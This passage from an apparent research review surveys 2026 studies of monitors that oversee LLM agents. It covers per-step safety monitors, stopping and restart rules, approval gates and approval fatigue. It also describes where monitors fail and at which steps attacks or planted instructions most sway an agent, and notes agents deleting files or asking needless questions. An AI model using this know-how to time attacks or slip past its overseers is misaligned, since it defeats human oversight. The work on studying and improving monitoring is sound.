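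### What the learned rule gained

Li and colleagues then trained a rule to predict Δ from all 14 measures and the step number. When the predicted benefit first passes a threshold, the rule gives advice based on past failures. They set the threshold so that the rule would interrupt only between 5% and 30% of the successful training runs. For comparison, they rebuilt five triggers from earlier research, which also rely on uncertainty.

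| Score when the monitor acts during the run | No help | Best earlier trigger | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The reported average gain over no help is 7.8 points, which includes six settings where the monitor sees the finished run and rolls it back before anyone accepts the result. Nearly half of the total gain comes from Qwen on ALFWorld. When the monitor acts during the run, the average gain is 6.9 points, only 1.2 points more than with the best earlier trigger. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned rule, because the best earlier trigger varies from row to row and nobody would know in advance which to use.

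A much cruder policy helps every run once, at a step chosen from the training runs. It raised Qwen's score on ALFWorld to 69.0, close to the learned rule's 71.1, but cut Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points. So choosing which runs to help matters most where help often disrupts good runs, largely because it avoids those disruptions. More interventions per run added fairly little. When the researchers allowed up to five on AppWorld with Gemma, a single intervention gave at least 70% of the best gain for every method that gained anything.

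The rule's training target also mattered. With Gemma on AppWorld, the rollback version scored 73.4. Trained instead on success probabilities estimated from rollouts, the V of earlier sections, the rule scored 71.4. Trained on simple labels of failed and successful runs, it scored 69.3, hardly better than no help. V is the agent's chance of success, but a supervisor needs to know how much a particular kind of help would change that chance. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, about 44 continuations per run, and researchers would have to repeat it for a new agent or a new kind of help.

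### Stopping before the harm is done

In those tests, the only consequence of late help was that the score did not rise. But when an agent is about to leak data or delete a folder, an alarm one step late cannot prevent the harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to check each proposed action before it runs and output "continue", "ask" or "stop".

In every unsafe training run, a language model marked the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step, after which stopping no longer averts the harm. Before the first sign, the monitor receives +1 for continuing and −1 for anything else. Between the sign and the violation, it receives +1 for asking and +0.5 for stopping. At the last preventable step, it receives a positive reward only for stopping. Training excludes later steps because, if late alarms were rewarded,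 a monitor could score well by waiting until the evidence was unmistakable, often after a harmful action such as sending an email was complete.

The test used 4,033 runs from five safety benchmarks and counted an alarm in an unsafe run only if it came by the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
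| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 48.7% |

ShieldAgent misses very few unsafe runs because it interrupts about two-thirds of the safe ones. The smaller StepSafe model misses fewer unsafe runs and interrupts fewer safe ones than StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model, does better than even the larger StepSafe model when given a suitable prompt. Counting only alarms raised by the deadline lowers Qwen3Guard's detection rate from 43.7% of unsafe runs to 24.4%.

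Among unsafe runs with at least one action before the harmful one, the smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% and one action earlier in 29.4%. In 19.5%, it intervened two or more actions earlier. The main measure counts those early alarms as successes, although some were probably false alarms that happened to occur in unsafe runs.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the test runs are short, with few actions before the harm. Short runs make any monitor that checks every step look better, because it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The smaller model interrupted 20% of safe test runs. If those runs were as long as the training runs, which averaged about seven labeled steps, and false alarms were equally likely at each step, its false-alarm rate was about 3% per step. At that rate, it would interrupt 89% of safe runs with 70 steps. A monitor for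 long runs therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate per step, or a rule that interrupts a run only after evidence has built up.

### Waiting for evidence to build up

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, designed a rule of that kind to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. Their monitor combines simple observations, such as a repeated action or a failed tool call, into a yes-or-no signal X at each step. The signal feeds a running total of evidence, which starts at 1:

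E_t = E_{t−1} × exp(λX_t) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

Here p₀ is a reference rate for the signal, set between the rates typical of successful and failing runs, and λ controls how strongly each step counts. The system stops the run when E reaches 1/α. If the signal stays below the reference rate in successful runs, E rarely gets that high. The researchers prove a limit on the probability of stopping a successful run if future runs resemble the training runs and swapping a few training runs for others would not change the learned rule much.

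In the experiment, p₀ was 0.78, λ was 0.328 and α was 0.01. With these values, a step with the signal multiplies the evidence, E, by 1.066, and a step without it multiplies E by 0.768. Even if the signal appears at every step, E takes 73 steps to reach 100, and one step without the signal cancels about four steps with it. The rule therefore detects long stretches of trouble but can't react to one decisive step.

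Chen and colleagues tested the stopping rule on 120 runs by a model with 8 billion parameters, 22 of which would have succeeded if left to finish. The rule stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and used 34% fewer tokens than letting every run finish. Among the runs it didn't stop, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs. The false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that the rule stopped, was 13.6%, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 35%. Because most runs failed, stopping 32 at random would also stop three or fewer successful ones about one time in ten. The token saving is therefore much better established than the rule's ability to pick out failing runs.

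### Stopping and restarting coding agents

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* uses a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as the monitor. The monitor reads the task and the last eight steps, and it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps because its predictions are noisy there. The researchers trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on that agent and three others. With a target of mistakenly stopping 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens.

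For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved about two-thirds of its tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate lowers the success rate by roughly three percentage points if nobody restarts the stopped runs. The saving was 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for an earlier monitor and 11.4%, more than half as much, for a rule based only on the number of steps taken.

The researchers then raised the false-alarm target to 25% and restarted every stopped run. Success rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old one's edits, but only to 66.8% when it started from scratch. At a 10% target, restarting with edits raised success by 3 to 4 points across three agents and used 21% to 37% more tokens than no monitoring.

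Another doubt is that such monitors may recognise hard tasks rather than failing runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. A monitor that recognises only the task would have an AUROC of 0.90 over equal numbers of runs on both, but it could not tell a successful run from a failed one on either task. Li and colleagues had only one run per agent and task, so task difficulty could account for part of their 0.73.

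*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 147,002 coding runs that included many attempts at the same tasks. Within the first 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs in the main collection had executed tests. Yet a monitor adapted from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* had an AUROC of 0.50 (chance level) when comparing attempts at the same task, and simpler models did no better.

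They also simulated restarting runs from scratch under a fixed token limit, with each new attempt getting only the tokens the old one had left. Restarting the runs predicted to do worst beat restarting random runs by up to 2 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks, while choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.1 and +0.2 points. Letting every run continue did better than either policy in 216 of 224 combinations of limit and threshold.

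These results don't contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that restarting from some points nearly doubled the success rate. Shen and colleagues used hundreds of rollouts per run to choose those points, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues used only what a monitor could read early in a run. The results also don't rule out better predictions later in a run, when *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* raises its alarms.

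*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that interventions triggered by even perfect predictions would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent midway often fails or derails it. When interventions would disrupt more runs than they rescue, the paper recommends choosing among finished attempts instead. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. By that test, the 5-point gain from reusing edits is the strongest result for stopping coding agents midway, though a fair comparison would also give the unmonitored agent the extra tokens.

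### Limiting the checks themselves

All these monitors read the run continuously. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how many times an agent can check the outside world. The agent makes these checks itself, so this is only an analogy to supervision, but the scheduling problem is similar. For example, an agent might have to release an order once a supplier's portal shows that an inspection has passed, and each visit to the portal uses up part of its budget.

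Checking everything relevant in a simulated week took about 209 queries, but the agent was limited to 10 or 21. Di and colleagues computed the best schedules for past weeks in hindsight, then trained a simple model to imitate those schedules using only information available at the time. They compared the model with checks at equal intervals and with a hand-written rule that checks when a deadline approaches. The table shows how many queries each schedule needed to match the trained model.

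| Budget of the learned schedule | Learned | Near deadlines | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 1 | 1.5 times as many | 4.2 to 4.7 times |
| 21 queries | 1 | 1.2 times as many | 3.5 to 4.1 times |

Equal spacing did badly, and the deadline rule, which involves no learning, closed most of the gap with the learned schedule. With equal budgets, the learned schedule scored about 2 to 2.6 points higher than the deadline rule on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed events and mistaken actions. A false alarm here only wastes a query, so these scores do not reflect the disruption that made false alarms so harmful in the steering tests.

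Saving queries for later helped only when they were very scarce. With 10 queries, the best schedule in hindsight was 0.7 points better than one that always made the most useful check at the moment. The lead fell to 0.4 points with 21 queries and vanished with 31 or 42. In a separate test with 21 queries, the lead reappeared when the researchers added 21 more events to the week. A supervisor with enough queries to check every step that looks risky therefore has little reason to save them for later, at least when the risk scores are good.

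In a team of agents, the supervisor must also decide whose output to watch. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) adapts a method from factories, where engineers place sensors to trace a defect to the machine that caused it. The method divides a run into stages and estimates how much of an abnormal deviation passes from each stage to the next. If every stage passes on 90% of a deviation, 73% remains after three stages, so watching one late output can reveal many earlier faults. At 30%, less than 3% remains, and the supervisor needs to watch an output near each possible source. The method then picks the set of outputs that best distinguishes the possible sources.

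For Magentic-One, monitoring 10% of the stages was as good for diagnosing failures as monitoring all of them, but even full monitoring identified the faulty step in only 39% of failures, compared with 14% for random guesses. A benchmark of chained tool calls needed much wider coverage. In a third system, ignoring the outputs of either of two agents made the diagnosis more accurate, so additional monitoring can do harm even when it adds no overhead. Zhang and colleagues diagnosed all of these failures after they happened and did not test whether monitoring at the chosen points could prevent them.

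### Confidence and uncertainty as triggers

Timed attacks on game-playing agents strike when the policy strongly prefers one action. But many forks in text occur where the model is uncertain, and in CARL's search agents the critical states had higher entropy than the rest. Ko and colleagues report that larger models have a greater share of their cliffs at confident tokens. These findings seem to conflict on whether a supervisor should intervene when the agent's confidence is high or when it is low.

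The contradiction disappears once we separate how likely the agent is to choose badly from how much a bad choice lowers its chance of success. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the better one gives a chance of success higher by g. The agent takes the better action with probability p. An attacker who forces the worse action lowers the agent's chance of success by p × g. Without interference, the agent's chance of success is (1 − p) × g lower than if it always chose the better action.

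| Situation | p | g | Entropy | Loss if an attacker forces the worse action | Average loss from the agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.792 | 0.008 |
| Uncertain, and the choice matters | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Uncertain, but the choice hardly matters | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.792 |

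The game attacks target steps where a wrong move has serious consequences. A well-trained policy is confident at those steps, but its confidence offers little protection because an altered image can still make it choose the wrong move. Forks in text are points where the agent may go wrong without an attack. This can happen only if the agent has a real chance of choosing either way.

The confident cliffs are mostly sampling error, as shown earlier. Models do make confident mistakes, as in the last row, but these don't show up as cliffs.

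Planted instructions probably fall between these cases. An attacker can influence the agent's action only through text, and an undecided agent may need less of a push. If so, the agent would be easiest to sway at uncertain steps, but swaying it would often have the greatest consequences at confident ones, so the most dangerous step would lie somewhere in between. Testing this would require recording the agent's confidence when it reads the instruction.

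An entropy trigger checks uncertain choices whether or not they matter, so it wastes some checks, and it misses confident mistakes. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On AppWorld, two triggers that used only token entropy and the step number gained at most 1.0 point. On ALFWorld with Gemma, one of them came within 0.6 points of the learned rule, so entropy is nearly sufficient in some settings. For Gemma on AppWorld, higher entropy went with more benefit from one kind of help but less from another.

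Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve the problem, since Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. P(True) may work better than entropy because it evaluates the chosen action instead of measuring how evenly the probability is spread, which could help separate confident mistakes from confident correct steps. Against an attacker, though, the supervisor needs to estimate how consequential each step is, and neither entropy nor P(True) measures that.

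### Approval before irreversible actions

A monitor can roughly estimate the consequences of an agent's next action from the type of action, without modeling the agent's internal reasoning. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong.

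A rule based on position, such as a check at every tenth step, would catch a payment only by chance, while a rule requiring approval for payments applies whenever one occurs. An approval rule also suits the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, most of which were irreversible. Position-based rules are more useful for events that happen at a fixed point in the run, such as the plan at the start or the submission at the end. None of the tests above compares the two kinds of rule directly.

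A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss a violation that results from several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent could copy invoice details into a working file, which is harmless, and later share that file with the auditor, which looks like its assigned task. The paper proposes an interface that tracks where information came from and shows the person the combined consequence of the actions so far.

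Deployed products are often much less selective than the approval gate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that ask for approval during a run and found that most ask about every command or every call to an outside service. People respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

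These reports cover only failures and don't count the sessions that went well, so we can't tell from them how much automatic approval raises the risk. They do suggest that monitoring is limited by how much attention a person can give it. Suppose a session produces 200 requests, one of them dangerous, and the user will read only 20 carefully. If the user picks those 20 at random, they will read the dangerous request carefully 10% of the time. Now suppose a filter automatically approves the 180 requests it judges low-risk, and wrongly includes the dangerous one 15% of the time. The user carefully reads the remaining 20, which include the dangerous request 85% of the time. A filter that makes many mistakes can therefore still be much safer than asking the user about every request.

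Agents can also take up a supervisor's attention by asking needless questions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested five small open models on requests with only one possible meaning, such as sending the only draft addressed to a certain person. Four of the models asked a needless question 84% to 90% of the time. An instruction in the prompt increased the burden on a simulated supervisor. Adjusting a model's internal activity removed more than half of that burden when the adjustment was made only where the model seemed to have the answer but was about to ask. The models still asked when a request was ambiguous.
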